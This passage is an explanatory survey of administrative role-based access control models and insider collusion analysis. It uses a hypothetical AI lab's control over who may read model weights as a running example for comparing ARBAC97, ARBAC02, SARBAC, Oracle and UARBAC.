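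Administrators may add an edge between two roles that have the same smallest authority range. If a new edge connects a role inside an authority range to one outside it, the range must remain encapsulated. In Li and Mao's example, a department officer tries to make QE1 junior to PL2 but fails, because PL2 would then be above a project 1 role without being above PL1.

When an administrator removes an edge, RRA97 preserves the relationships that the edge implied, so the removal has less effect than the administrator might expect. Li and Mao describe a company where architects are senior to engineers. Just before a product release, the company makes engineers senior to quality assurance to let them help with testing, and it removes that edge after the release. The engineers lose the testing permissions, but the architects, who had them only through the engineers, keep them. If an AI lab gave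 researchers temporary access to weights in this way, a head of research above them would still have access after the lab removed the edge. Oracle avoids this problem by recording which relationships somebody explicitly added and deriving the rest from those.

Deleting an edge can also break encapsulation. If the department officer removes the edge between ED and E1, ED stays below PE1 and QE1 but not E1, so (E1, PL1) is no longer encapsulated. Crampton pointed out that the published rules for removing edges don't prevent this, and proposed an extra condition.

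Nobody may delete a role that serves as an end point in the administrative rules, because the rules would then refer to a role that doesn't exist. An administrator can only deactivate it. Its members can then no longer use it, but roles above it still inherit its permissions. R3 uses WeightRead as an end point, so if the lab deactivated WeightRead in an emergency, any role senior to it would still have access to the weights.

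Under these restrictions, ARBAC97 permitted only two of the 13 changes to the engineering hierarchy that Crampton and Loizou tried in *Administrative Scope*, none of which they considered unreasonable. They chose the changes themselves, to compare ARBAC97 with a rival model of their own, so the ratio means little. But when the rules block a local administrator, the request goes to the chief security officer, who becomes busier and more powerful.

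### Weight access without joining WeightRead

The example lab has no can_assignp or can_modify rules yet, so only Sofia can change what a role permits. Suppose she wants Ben to manage the researchers' tools and writes this rule:

can_assignp(TeamAdmin, true, [Research, Research])

Ben can now attach any permission to Research, including "read checkpoints", which until now only WeightRead has had. If he attaches that one, every researcher can read the weights, and so can anyone he later adds to Research under R2. R2 then becomes, in effect, a rule for granting weight access. Ben can do all this without Cleo's consent, which R3 was meant to require.

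Making Research senior to WeightRead has the same result, and also gives Research any other permissions WeightRead has. In a lab without a hierarchy there are no ranges for can_modify to cover, so only Sofia could add this edge. But suppose the lab later places Research and WeightRead above Staff and below a new role called Head, and gives Ben the range (Staff, Head). The range is encapsulated and contains both roles, so Ben may put one above the other. Encapsulation only protects roles outside a range from changes inside it, so the lab should keep WeightRead out of every authority range, for example by placing no role above it.

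Here is how the three ways of giving Dan access compare, if he is already a researcher:

| Change | Who gains weight access | WeightRead's direct members | Does Dan still pass the test ¬WeightRead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo adds Dan to WeightRead | Dan | Dan joins the list | No |
| Ben attaches "read checkpoints" to Research | Every researcher | No change | Yes |
| Sofia makes Research senior to WeightRead | Every researcher | No change | No |

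A reviewer who checks only the list of direct members would miss the second and third changes. The last column shows that the second is more dangerous. Conditions on users also count members of senior roles, so after Sofia's change every researcher counts as a member of WeightRead, and the repaired version of R4 would keep them out of Audit. But separation of duty between two roles fails once a third role gets the sensitive permission. After Ben's change, every rule still treats Dan as outside WeightRead, so Ana could put him in Audit, and even the standing constraint that separates the two roles would not stop her.

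As a partial remedy, Sandhu and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive permissions in one role and having every can_assignp rule exclude permissions that role holds. Ben's rule would then have the condition ¬WeightRead, and he could not attach a permission that WeightRead holds. But if he could also detach permissions from WeightRead, he could first remove "read checkpoints" from it, and that permission would then pass the test. The condition also excludes only the exact permissions that WeightRead has, so a broader one, such as permission to read everything in the storage system, would pass even though it includes the checkpoints. A standing constraint that only WeightRead may hold "read checkpoints" would fix the first weakness but not the second.

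To find everyone with a permission p, a reviewer has to combine user assignments, permission assignments and the hierarchy:

holders(p) = { u : (u, r) ∈ UA and (p, r′) ∈ PA for some r ≥ r′ }

The lab would need to recompute this set for each permission that gives access to the weights whenever any of the three changes. Even then, the lab would see only access granted through roles. Sandhu and colleagues note that PRA97 is hard to enforce in Unix and Windows NT because those systems attach permissions to individual objects. Commercial cloud platforms raise similar difficulties.

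### What only the chief security officer controls

Crampton and Loizou count eleven components in RBAC96 and ARBAC97 together. ARBAC97 has rules for changing four of them: the ordinary roles, their hierarchy, UA and PA. It has no rules for changing the administrative roles, their members, their hierarchy or the five main rule tables, so only the chief security officer can change these.

Li and Mao count nine rule tables, because they include those for abilities and groups, and they doubt that one office could maintain them all in a large organisation. The chief security officer must also write a rule for each new role outside the existing ranges before anyone else can add members to it. Crampton and Loizou thought ARBAC97 could probably be extended to administrative roles. For example, a rule might let the department officer appoint any project lead as the project's security officer. That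 would reduce the chief security officer's work, but it would also give the department officer a way to choose who holds administrative power.

In the example lab, Sofia can give Dan access to the checkpoints without adding him to WeightRead herself. She can change R3 so that anyone qualifies, attach "read checkpoints" to Staff, or put Dan in WeightAdmin and let him add himself to WeightRead. ARBAC97 requires no one else's consent for any of these.

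Sandhu and Bhamidipati's Oracle version of PRA97 puts one account in charge of the rules, as their URA97 system did, but this account, called Rolemanager, can also use the permissions it administers. The procedures work only if the owner of each object gives Rolemanager every permission on it, along with the right to grant those permissions to others. If a lab managed its checkpoints this way, anyone who could log in as Rolemanager could read all the weights and decide who else could read them.

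## ARBAC02 and other ways to limit an administrator's domain

The role range in a can_assign rule determines which roles an administrator may fill, and the prerequisite condition determines the user pool, the set of people the administrator may choose from. ARBAC97 defines both in terms of roles, so an administrator's domain depends on how the organisation has arranged its role hierarchy. In 2002, Oh and Sandhu's *A Model for Role Administration Using Organization Structure* proposed a revised model, ARBAC02, that takes user pools from the organisation chart instead. Oh, Sandhu and Zhang published a fuller version in 2006, *An Effective Role Administration Model Using Organization Structure*.

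### Why roles make poor user pools

Suppose the engineering department hires Tom as a quality engineer. In Oh and colleagues' version of the department's rules, a project officer may add someone to QE1 only from E1, and to E1 only from ED. The senior officer may add someone to ED only from E. Tom therefore needs four assignments:

E → ED → E1 → QE1

QE1 inherits the permissions of the other three roles, so three of Tom's four records in UA add nothing to his access. A thousand engineers hired this way would have 4,000 records when 1,000 would be enough, and removing Tom from the system takes four revocations.

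The example somewhat overstates the problem. Even under these rules, the department officer may move any member of ED straight to QE1, which leaves three assignments. Oh and colleagues also warn that a project officer may lose authority over Tom if someone removes him from ED. But URA97's conditions also cover members of senior roles, so Tom still meets the condition for ED through QE1. The extra records matter mainly if he later leaves QE1, because without them he would no longer belong to the department.

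A more serious fault is that roles must also serve as user pools. Suppose the department keeps three staffing pools, H1, H2 and H3, and decides to take production engineers from H1 and quality engineers from H2. URA97's conditions can refer only to roles, so the department would have to turn the pools into roles and fit them into the hierarchy.

Sandhu and Munawer had already tried a smaller fix in an intermediate version, ARBAC99. *An Administration Concept for the Enterprise Role-Based Access Control Model* (Kern, Schaad and Moffett, 2003) illustrates it with an outside consultant who joins a project role, which qualifies them for other roles in the project. ARBAC99 lets an officer make the consultant an immobile member, who can use the role's permissions but can't use the membership to qualify for other roles. User pools in ARBAC99 still consist of roles, however.

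PRA97 has the same faults for permissions, and two more. An officer who may take permissions from a role may take any of them, however sensitive. Permissions can also flow out of the officer's range. Suppose Alice, the project 1 officer, may give PL1's permissions to QE1. If QL, a role outside her range, is senior to QE1, it inherits whatever she gives to QE1.

### Separate trees for people and permissions

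ARBAC02 keeps role ranges and the can_assign relation, and adds two trees of organisation units. The personnel department places each person in a unit of one tree, and the IT department places each permission in a unit of the other. Security officers then pick people and permissions from these units and assign them to roles. Belonging to a unit gives a person no access, unlike belonging to a user group in some other models, where security administrators manage the groups and attach them to roles.

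In the paper's example, the production division (PRD) contains the engineering department (ED), which contains projects PJ1 and PJ2. An "@" marks the name of a unit, because ED is also the name of a role. A person belongs to their own unit and to every unit that contains it. If UUA is the list of pairs that place users in units, and t′ ≤ t means that t′ is t or lies inside it, then:

members*(t) = { u : (u, t′) ∈ UUA for some t′ ≤ t }

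The personnel department has placed Tom in PJ1, so he belongs to @PJ1, @ED and @PRD. The director is assigned directly to ED and so doesn't belong to @PJ1.

A prerequisite condition can now mix units and roles:

can_assign(PSO1, @PJ1 ∧ ¬QE1, [PE1, PE1])

This rule lets Alice make anyone in project 1 a production engineer unless they are already a quality engineer. With the matching rule for QE1, Tom needs two steps instead of four. The personnel department puts him in PJ1, and Alice puts him in QE1. The staffing pools also become units, so the condition for production engineers can be @H1, and the role hierarchy doesn't change.

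Software that implements these conditions should follow the 2002 definition of "not", under which ¬@ED is true only of people who belong to neither ED nor any unit inside it. The 2006 paper reverses the direction of negated tests, so ¬@ED checks only ED and the units above it. Tom would pass that test, because his record names only PJ1, which is inside ED. A lab that used the 2006 definition in a rule meant to exclude contractors would let in anyone placed in a subunit of the contractors' unit.

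For permissions, the IT department puts what the whole division needs in PRD and what only project 1 needs in PJ1. An officer whose pool is @ED may draw on ED, PJ1 and PJ2, but not on PRD. Officers then work from the bottom of the role hierarchy upwards. They attach a permission that everyone needs to E and one that all of project 1 needs to E1, and they give special permissions to higher roles. Senior roles inherit the common permissions, so nobody has to attach the same one twice along a chain. Alice's rule becomes:

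can_assignp(PSO1, @PJ1, [E1, PL1))

Alice can no longer hand out a permission just because the project lead has it; the IT department must first have put it in PJ1. Oh and colleagues conclude that permissions no longer flow out of range, which is only partly true because QL is still senior to QE1 and inherits anything Alice attaches there. Their example also gives Alice two narrower rules that would stop her from attaching the same permission to both PE1 and QE1, but they have no effect because the broad rule above covers both roles without that test.

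The trees don't depend on roles, and Oh and colleagues also apply them to access control lists, where each object has its own list of who may use it. An officer for project 1 could then grant only permissions in @PJ1, and only to people in @PJ1.

### Integrity rules

The 2006 paper adds four rules to keep the administrators' domains consistent.

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | A senior administrative role's user pool and role range must include those of its juniors |
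| 2 | A senior administrative role's permission pool and role range must include those of its juniors |
| 3 | An administrator's new edge may carry permissions within their own pool or up to a larger one, but not from outside the pool, through it and out again |
| 4 | A more senior administrator's new edge may carry permissions from a larger pool into a smaller one, but it creates a potential risk |

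Rule 3 covers the earlier case in which Alice makes PE1 junior to QE1, which gives the outside role X the permissions of the outside role Y. RRA97 prevents this by keeping X and Y out of those positions. Rule 3 instead allows X and Y in those positions but forbids Alice from adding the edge between PE1 and QE1.

Rule 4 applies when an officer connects Y to PE1. Nothing has leaked yet, but a later edge could complete the path to X, so the rule permits the change and treats it as a warning. A lab would have to act on such warnings before anyone added the next edge. It would also have to decide which unit each role belongs to, because ARBAC02 places users and permissions, but not roles, in units.

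### A pretraining unit for the example lab

Suppose the example lab adopts ARBAC02 and creates a unit called @Pretraining for the team that trains its largest models. Ana fills the unit. R3, which let Cleo pick from all researchers outside Audit, becomes:

can_assign(WeightAdmin, @Pretraining ∧ ¬Audit, [WeightRead, WeightRead])

The number of administrators who must act now depends on where a person starts:

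| Person who is to join WeightRead | Old R3 | New R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no roles or unit | Ana, Ben, Cleo | Ana, Cleo |
| Researcher on another team | Cleo | Ana, Cleo |
| Researcher on the pretraining team | Cleo | Cleo |

This count is an informal version of the collusion number, the smallest number of insiders who must act together to reach a forbidden state. For an outsider such as Dan, it falls from three to two because Ben is no longer involved. For a researcher on another team, it rises from one to two. If 40 of a lab's 300 researchers worked on pretraining, Cleo alone could give weight access to any of the 300 under the old rule, but only to those 40 under the new one. This gain probably outweighs the weaker protection against outsiders, since most people who might misuse such access already work at the lab.

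The lab can also keep Ben's check by using the condition @Pretraining ∧ Research ∧ ¬Audit. An outsider then needs all three administrators again, and a researcher on another team still needs two. This brings back the extra assignment that ARBAC02 was designed to remove, but the added work is small for a role that few people hold.

The new rule also makes it easier to keep Cleo from adding herself. Kern and colleagues describe earlier work by Moffett in which security administrators could create access rights without having them, because each administrator stayed outside the group they could give access to. If Ana places Cleo in a security unit, Cleo fails the test for @Pretraining and can join WeightRead only if Ana moves her.

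Like ARBAC97, ARBAC02 checks the condition only when someone joins the role, so Dan would keep his weight access if Ana moved him out of @Pretraining.

### Trust in the personnel system

ARBAC02 has no rules about who may place people in units. Oh and colleagues leave the work of the personnel and IT departments outside the model and assume that somebody does it. Ana's can_assign rules limit her to Staff and Audit, but no rule limits whom she may put in @Pretraining. Anyone else who can edit the personnel database, including its technical administrator, has the same power, and so does any software that updates it. A clerk who corrects someone's team in the records might not know that the change makes that person eligible to read model weights.

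*The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob) describes how this worked at Dresdner Bank, which had 50,659 employees. The personnel department defined the roles and assigned people to them, and a nightly job copied its records into the access control system. Each application had its own administrator, who decided which access rights existed within it, and a second person had to confirm every change. The central access control staff linked roles to applications. They saw each right as a number, such as 203, and only the application's administrator knew what it meant.

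The bank's arrangement removed access more reliably than ARBAC02 does. Role assignments ended automatically when someone left the company or when a reorganisation made the assignments outdated. The close link to the personnel database was also risky, because deleting a person from the database deleted their work too.

The controls failed for consultants, freelancers and temporary staff, of whom the bank had hundreds at a time. The personnel database didn't include them, so the access control staff created their identifiers and attached applications directly to those identifiers. One group therefore did work that the bank otherwise divided among several. When a project ended, the staff usually deactivated these accounts rather than deleting them, because many of the same people came back. Schaad and colleagues report that the bank knew about the problem and planned to fix it.

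An AI lab would face the same difficulty with service accounts, which have no personnel records. If Cleo's team added service accounts to @Pretraining, the pool from which she chooses, a single administrator could create an account and give it weight access. The lab could instead put service accounts in a separate unit and have someone outside Cleo's team add them to it.

Kern and colleagues worked with another European bank, which had about 70,000 users. Its personnel system created and deleted accounts and assigned the main roles automatically, while local administrators added further roles within their branches. Kern and colleagues warn that companies have to control who may edit the details in a user's record, because those details often trigger role assignments. Their software could restrict an administrator to particular fields, so that a help desk employee, for instance, could only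 reset passwords in a region. If a lab fills @Pretraining from a "team" field, anyone who can edit that field holds part of the power to grant weight access.

### Administrative scope

ARBAC02 changes where the people come from but still uses ranges to say which roles an administrator may fill. Crampton and Loizou replaced the ranges with administrative scope, which anyone can compute from the hierarchy. They called their model SARBAC, for scoped administration of role-based access control. The scope of a role r is:

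σ(r) = { s ≤ r : every role t ≥ s satisfies t ≥ r or t ≤ r }

Informally, a role s is in the scope of a role r if every path upwards from s goes through r. A change to s can't then affect any role unrelated to r. In the engineering department, the scope of PL1 is PL1, PE1, QE1 and E1. ED is junior to PL1 but outside its scope, because another path up from ED goes through project 2.

Scopes are simplest in a tree. Suppose a lab puts TrainLead and ProductLead directly below Head, and Research and WeightRead directly below TrainLead.

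| Role | Administrative scope |
|---|---|
| Head | All five roles |
| TrainLead | TrainLead, Research, WeightRead |
| ProductLead | ProductLead |
| Research | Research |
| WeightRead | WeightRead |

Now suppose Head creates a role called Tester, below Head and above WeightRead. One path up from WeightRead then bypasses TrainLead, so WeightRead drops out of TrainLead's scope and only Head can administer it. This prevents TrainLead from adding a permission to WeightRead that the testers would inherit. Crampton later proved that any two scopes are either separate or nested, so each role in someone else's scope has a single closest administrator, called its "line manager".

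In this tree, members of TrainLead can both read the weights and administer WeightRead. SARBAC can separate these two powers with a relation called admin-authority, which gives an administrative role control over TrainLead's scope. Crampton and Loizou stress that members of the administrative role can then administer the roles in that scope without belonging to them.

SARBAC attaches the condition for joining a role to the role itself, so, unlike in ARBAC97, the condition is the same whichever administrator assigns the user. These conditions can require a user to already hold certain roles but can't exclude users who hold others, and Crampton and Loizou leave separation of duty to a separate constraint language.

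A larger weakness for weight access is that administrators may change the conditions on roles in their scope, and may add any condition whose roles are also in their scope. An empty condition names no roles, so they may always add it, and everyone meets it. If Cleo's scope included WeightRead, she could add an empty condition and then admit anyone. Under ARBAC97, she would need Sofia to change R3.

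This freedom is partly deliberate. Crampton and Loizou compared the models on 13 changes to the engineering hierarchy, of which SARBAC allowed 11 and ARBAC97 two. But administrators can reduce their own domains by accident. If an administrator in the role PL1 deletes the edge between PL1 and PE1, the system links PE1 directly to the director to preserve inheritance, and PE1 leaves PL1's scope. Crampton later proposed stricter versions that block such changes.

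In another example from Li and Mao, the project officer deletes PL1 and unexpectedly loses control of E1, but not of PE1 or QE1. This happens if one computes the scopes of PE1 and QE1 separately, because neither role is on every path up from E1. Crampton and Loizou's original formula treats the two roles as a group. Every path up from E1 goes through one of them, so the officer keeps control of E1.

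### Hierarchies that don't match the organisation

Li and Mao object more broadly to using the role hierarchy to define an administrator's domain. Companies usually divide administration by department or branch but define roles by job function, so two roles in the same department may be unrelated in the hierarchy. They cite Dresdner Bank, whose system had about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. Each role combined one of 65 official positions, such as group manager, with one of 368 job functions, such as financial analyst. These roles didn't specify a branch, so a range of roles couldn't represent one.

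Kern and colleagues had reached the same view while installing their software at large companies, and gave three reasons:

- Inheritance can run the wrong way. A bank may give its most general permissions to a role for the whole bank, from which regional and branch roles inherit. A regional administrator, however, should control the branches below and nothing at the level of the whole bank.
- Roles and domains follow different criteria. A company may have a single cashier role, but no administrator is responsible for all of its cashiers.
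- Companies divide different kinds of administration differently. They may manage users by department, roles centrally and permissions by computer system.

ARBAC97 and SARBAC allow almost no delegation in some role hierarchies. In one company that Kern and colleagues describe, the managers of each group of resources create functional roles, and departments build business roles on top of them. Li and Mao point out that a two-layer hierarchy like this contains no encapsulated range and no role whose scope extends beyond itself. A central administrator would have to connect every business role to its functional roles.

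Li and Mao count ARBAC02 among the models with this fault, but they cite only the 2002 paper, which left RRA97 unchanged. The 2006 version partly addresses the objection. A branch administrator can appoint cashiers from the branch's unit, even though the cashier role is common to the whole bank. Under the integrity rules, whether a new edge is allowed also depends on units. But the roles an administrator may fill still form a range in the hierarchy, as do the roles they may rearrange. An organisation can list roles one by one in a can_assign rule, as in ARBAC97, but must then keep the lists up to date.

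Kern and colleagues avoid this by putting roles into organisational "scopes" along with users and permissions. The company defines these scopes itself rather than deriving them from SARBAC's formula. An administrator's authority can cover one scope or everything beneath it, with exceptions. For example, central administrators might manage everything except the personnel department. In the company with two layers of roles, resource managers also decide which departments may use each functional role, and a department's role administrator sees only the functional roles that department may use. An AI lab could likewise have the owner of the checkpoints decide which departments' administrators can use WeightRead. The software also had a setting for super administrators, who could do everything, because every customer had some.

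### Oracle's admin option

Oracle's database has had roles since the early 1990s, and its method of delegation is much simpler. A user who receives a role "with admin option" may grant it to other users and roles and take it away. Whoever creates a role receives this option automatically. A user with a separate privilege may grant any role in the system.

The admin option doesn't limit who may receive the role, and it makes the administrator a member of the role. In the example lab, Cleo would have to hold WeightRead herself to administer it, so she could read the checkpoints. She could also grant the role to anyone with an account, without involving Ana or Ben. Li and Mao criticise both features, and add that granting authority role by role becomes unworkable when a company has thousands of roles.

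### UARBAC

Li and Mao drew up six requirements for an administrative model and judged the existing models by them.

| Requirement | ARBAC97 | SARBAC | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many administrators can share the work in a large system | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The model doesn't dictate how to divide domains | No | No | Partly |
| Equivalent sequences of changes have the same result | No | No | Yes |
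| An administrator can undo a change | No | No | Yes |
| Changes have no surprising effects | Partly | No | Yes |
| Administration uses the ordinary machinery of roles and permissions | No | No | Yes |

The third requirement means, for example, that creating a role and then linking it to others should have the same result as creating it with the links already in place. In ARBAC97, a local administrator can't create an unlinked role.

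Li and Mao designed UARBAC to meet all six requirements, and they judge that it does. The requirements mostly concern convenience and scale. None of them addresses how much damage a dishonest administrator could do, or whether a grant should need a second person.

UARBAC treats users and roles as objects, like files, and controls administration through permissions on them. To give role r to user u, an administrator needs two permissions:

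[role, r, grant] and [user, u, empower]

The "grant" permission on a role lets an administrator give out that role, and the "empower" permission on a user lets them add to that user's power. Cleo could have "grant" for WeightRead without being a member, and the lab could withhold "empower" for her own account so that she couldn't add herself. Removal is easier than granting, because an administrator with full authority over either the role or the user can remove the user from the role. Someone who manages Dan's account could therefore end his weight access without any authority over WeightRead.

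Listing every user and role separately would be impractical in a large company, so an extended version gives each object parameters, such as its organisation unit. One permission can then cover every user in a unit. In the lab, Cleo could have "grant" for WeightRead and "empower" for users in the Pretraining unit.

UARBAC also covers the step that ARBAC02 leaves to the personnel department. To move Dan into Pretraining, Ana would need full authority over him in his current unit and permission to create users in Pretraining. The lab could give her that permission for every other unit and reserve Pretraining for somebody else. However, UARBAC has no prerequisite conditions, so it can't express the test ¬Audit, and the lab would need a standing constraint to keep auditors out of WeightRead.

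Ninglekhu and Krishnan later showed that a single kind of rule can reproduce the user and permission assignments of ARBAC97, ARBAC02 and UARBAC. Their model represents administrative roles, organisation units and UARBAC's permissions as attributes of the administrator, the user or the permission. A lab whose software supports such rules could therefore use @Pretraining as a condition without adopting the rest of ARBAC02. Ninglekhu and Krishnan left changes to the role hierarchy for future work.

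If Dan has an account but no roles and isn't on the pretraining team, the models compare as follows:

| Model | Whom Cleo may add to WeightRead | Administrators Dan needs |
|---|---|---|
| ARBAC97 with R1 to R3 | Researchers outside Audit | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| ARBAC02 with the new R3 | Members of @Pretraining outside Audit | Ana, Cleo |
| SARBAC, with WeightRead in Cleo's scope | Anyone, after she adds an empty condition | Cleo |
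| Oracle's admin option | Anyone with an account | Cleo |
| UARBAC with units | Users in the Pretraining unit | Ana, Cleo |

In all five, Cleo's grant takes effect as soon as she makes it. UARBAC requires two permissions, but the same person must hold both.

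## What insiders who assign roles can reach

Because people get permissions only through roles, it can seem that insiders who control role assignment can reach any permission in the system. Under ARBAC97 they usually can't. An administrator can reach the permissions of each role in their range that some willing user can join, either because the user already meets the condition or because the administrator can make them eligible. For a group M of administrators:

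reach(M) = ⋃ { permissions(r) : M can put some willing user in role r }

Here permissions(r) includes the permissions r inherits. The willing user may be an accomplice, a service account that one of the administrators controls, or an administrator.

In the engineering department that Sandhu and colleagues describe, the reach of a security officer depends heavily on rank:

| Officer acting alone | Willing user | What the officer can reach |
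|---|---|---|
| PSO1 | A member of ED | The permissions of E1, PE1 and QE1 |
| DSO | A member of ED | The permissions of all eight project roles |
| SSO | Any employee | Every permission in the department |

The senior officer can reach every permission because that officer's range includes DIR, which inherits from every other role. The department officer can reach all permissions except those attached directly to DIR.

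An administrator doesn't need an all-powerful role if the ranges of roles they can assign together cover every role. Making some of those roles mutually exclusive gives little protection, because an administrator with two accomplices can assign a different role to each.

In the example lab, only Sofia has such wide powers. Ana can assign people to Staff and Audit, Ben to Research, and Cleo to WeightRead. But each of them can make a person eligible for the role the next one assigns, so the lab has to work out what they could do together. An administrator who can appoint other administrators may also reach everything, and ARBAC97 reserves that power for the chief security officer.

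### The safety problem

Researchers were studying who could eventually obtain a right before role-based access control existed. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented a system's protection as an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table. A typical command checks that one subject owns a file, then gives another subject the right to read it.

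A command "leaks" a right if it enters the right in a cell that didn't contain it. The safety problem is to decide whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can leak a given right. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide this for every system that their commands can describe.

Leaks in this sense aren't necessarily bad, since any useful system lets people share files. An owner about to give a colleague access wants to know whether that access could then spread to people who shouldn't have it. But the owner could spread it too, so the test would always return "unsafe". Harrison and colleagues therefore suggested deleting the owner from the table before the test, along with any other "reliable" subjects who could pass on the right but whom the owner trusts not to. Later work on roles excludes trusted administrators in much the same way.

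Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected two errors in the 1976 paper and questioned its definition of safety. Under that definition, a right leaks if it enters a cell that lacked it immediately beforehand. If Dan can read the weights, loses that right on Monday and gets it back on Tuesday, the right has leaked. Tripunitara and Li think Harrison and colleagues probably meant to count only cells that lacked the right at the start.

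Tripunitara and Li distinguish between whether a right can appear anywhere in the table and whether a particular subject can get a particular right to a particular object. An AI lab usually wants to know the second, for instance whether Dan can get permission to read the checkpoints. Tripunitara and Li showed that no algorithm can answer that question for every system either.

URA97's rules are much more restricted than these commands, and a computer can always answer the question for them. Some papers have stated the opposite, but according to Jha and colleagues, those papers relied on proofs about extended models, one of which also allows changes to the can_assign and can_revoke rules.

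### Trusted users

In *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara apply the safety question to role administration. They ask what could happen if a chosen set of trusted users made no role assignments. The organisation trusts these users not to break its security requirements, although they could.

In one example, a manager may appoint a project lead from among the full-time engineers, and only Carol, who works in human resources, can make someone full-time. If the organisation trusts Carol, a part-time engineer can't become project lead, whatever the manager does. If it doesn't trust her, the engineer can, because Carol can grant full-time status and the manager can then make the appointment.

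The same method can test whether everyone who gets a permission must belong to a certain role. Suppose everyone in WeightRead is also in Research, and the lab wants to know whether this could change. Under R1 to R4 it can't unless Sofia acts, because only she can remove people from Research. If the lab lets Ben remove people too, someone he removes could keep weight access.

Trusted users sometimes have to make changes that the analysis assumed they wouldn't make. Li and Tripunitara recommend that these users first repeat the analysis with the change included, and make the change only if the system would still meet its security requirements. A trusted user who means harm can skip this step.

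### Counting insiders

Identity administrators fit poorly into a division between trusted and untrusted people. The lab can't assume that they will never misuse their powers, but it may reasonably doubt that all of them would do so together. In their 2005 paper, Jha and colleagues therefore use three groups:

| Group | Assumption | In the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted people | Start no changes | Sofia |
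| Insiders | Up to k of them may misuse their powers | Ana, Ben and Cleo |
| Untrusted people | Do anything the rules allow, and may collude with insiders and each other | Dan and everyone else |

The administrative insider threat assessment problem is to decide whether some set of k insiders, helped by the untrusted people, can bring about a forbidden state. If they can't, it takes at least k + 1 insiders. The collusion number is the smallest k for which they can. Write I for the insiders, N for the untrusted people and q for the forbidden state:

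c(q) = min { |M| : M ⊆ I, and M ∪ N can bring about q }

If there are no insiders and k is zero, this becomes the earlier question about trusted users.

In most access control systems, one person carries out each action. The definition also allows actions that need several people, so it can represent a grant that requires a second approver.

### Three administrators at a bank

Jha and colleagues illustrate the problem with the bank where Bob became both a cashier and a loan officer. It has separate administrators for human resources, retail and loans, and it wants nobody to hold both roles unless at least three administrators have taken part. Bob starts with no roles, and the administrators can give him both in five steps:

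| Step | Administrator | Action | Condition | Bob's roles afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human resources | Adds Bob to Employee | None | Employee |
| 2 | Human resources | Adds Bob to Accountant | An employee, not a loan officer | Employee, Accountant |
| 3 | Retail | Adds Bob to Cashier | An accountant, not a loan officer | Employee, Accountant, Cashier |
| 4 | Human resources | Removes Bob from Accountant | None | Employee, Cashier |
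| 5 | Loans | Adds Bob to Personal Loan Officer | An employee, not an accountant | Employee, Cashier, Personal Loan Officer |

The bank also has a standing constraint that nobody may hold more than two of the roles Cashier, Teller, Accountant and Loan Officer. Bob ends up with exactly two, since a personal loan officer counts as a loan officer.

Doing this takes all three administrators, because only human resources can make Bob an accountant, only retail can make him a cashier, and only loans can make him a loan officer. The answer is therefore no for k = 2 and yes for k = 3, as the bank intended. Another standing constraint bars anyone from holding two of the three administrative roles, so one person can't take the place of two.

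The bank's protection is weaker for people who already hold some of the roles. Applying the same rules to other starting points gives smaller numbers:

| Bob's roles at the start | Administrators who must act | Collusion number |
|---|---|---|
| None | Human resources, retail, loans | 3 |
| Employee, Accountant, Cashier | Human resources, loans | 2 |
| Employee, Cashier | Loans | 1 |

The second row is a normal situation at this bank, which uses accountants as extra cashiers at busy times. If human resources later removes one of these accountants from the Accountant role, perhaps to tidy up the records, the loans administrator can complete the forbidden combination alone.

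Even a redundant record can change the insider count. *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, by Jha, Li and colleagues, is a later version of the 2005 paper. It leaves out the count and focuses on showing administrators "whom they are trusting". In its simpler bank example, nobody may be a cashier and a loan officer at once, and moving a person between these jobs must take at least two administrators.

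Carl, a cashier, becomes a loan officer in three steps. The retail administrator removes him from Cashier, another administrator adds him to Employee, and the loans administrator adds him to Loan Officer. The second step is needed because Carl belonged to Employee only by inheritance, through Cashier. If the system had also assigned him directly to Employee, two administrators would have been enough.

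### Collusion numbers for the example lab

In the example lab, the forbidden state is that Dan can read the weights without the lab having approved it. Under R1 to R3, the collusion number depends on how far he has already come:

| Dan's roles at the start | Insiders who must act | Collusion number |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ana, Ben, Cleo | 3 |
| Staff | Ben, Cleo | 2 |
| Staff, Research | Cleo | 1 |

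If Dan has no roles, he needs Ana, Ben and Cleo, because each is the only insider who can give him one of the roles he needs. A single insider is also enough if Cleo is in Research herself and no constraint stops her from adding herself to WeightRead.

The collusion number for the lab as a whole is the smallest number for any willing user:

c(weight access) = min { c(u can read the weights) : u is a willing user }

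The route that needs the fewest colluders therefore determines the collusion number. Cleo needs only one willing researcher who isn't in Audit, so the number is one. If the lab tests its rules only on new arrivals, it will wrongly conclude that three insiders must collude.

The figure of three also overstates the protection against new arrivals, because it counts everyone who must act, including people who may be honest. If Dan takes the job to steal the weights, Ana and Ben can process his arrival in good faith, and he then needs only Cleo to grant him access. A lab that wants Ana and Ben to act as a check on weight access would have to consult them when Cleo makes the grant.

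A rule that lets an insider remove people from a role can also make it possible to give someone weight access. Suppose Dan is in both Research and Audit. R3 excludes him, and none of the three insiders can remove him from Audit, so they can't give him weight access even if they all collude. If the lab allows Ana to remove people from Audit, she and Cleo can together give Dan access. Such a rule appears only to take permissions away, so a reviewer could easily approve it without noticing this effect.

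Jha and colleagues assume that only trusted people change the permissions of roles or the role hierarchy. The example lab would break this assumption if it adopted the rule that lets Ben attach any permission to Research. He could then attach "read checkpoints" and bypass Cleo:

| Dan's roles at the start | Fewest insiders under R1 to R3 | Fewest insiders if Ben can also attach permissions |
|---|---|---|
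| None | 3: Ana, Ben, Cleo | 2: Ana, Ben |
| Staff | 2: Ben, Cleo | 1: Ben |
| Staff, Research | 1: Cleo | 1: Ben or Cleo |

The lab therefore needs to ask whether Dan can get permission to read the weights by any means, not only by joining WeightRead.

The number of insiders an outsider needs also depends on how many people share the administrative work. If Ana receives Ben's administrative role while he is on leave, an outsider needs two insiders instead of three. The bank's constraint would prevent this unless Ana can reset Ben's password and log in as him.

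Adding more people to an administrative role doesn't change the collusion number, but it gives an outsider more people to approach. If WeightAdmin has five members instead of one, a researcher who wants the weights still needs help from only one administrator, who can be any of the five.

### When administrators can appoint administrators

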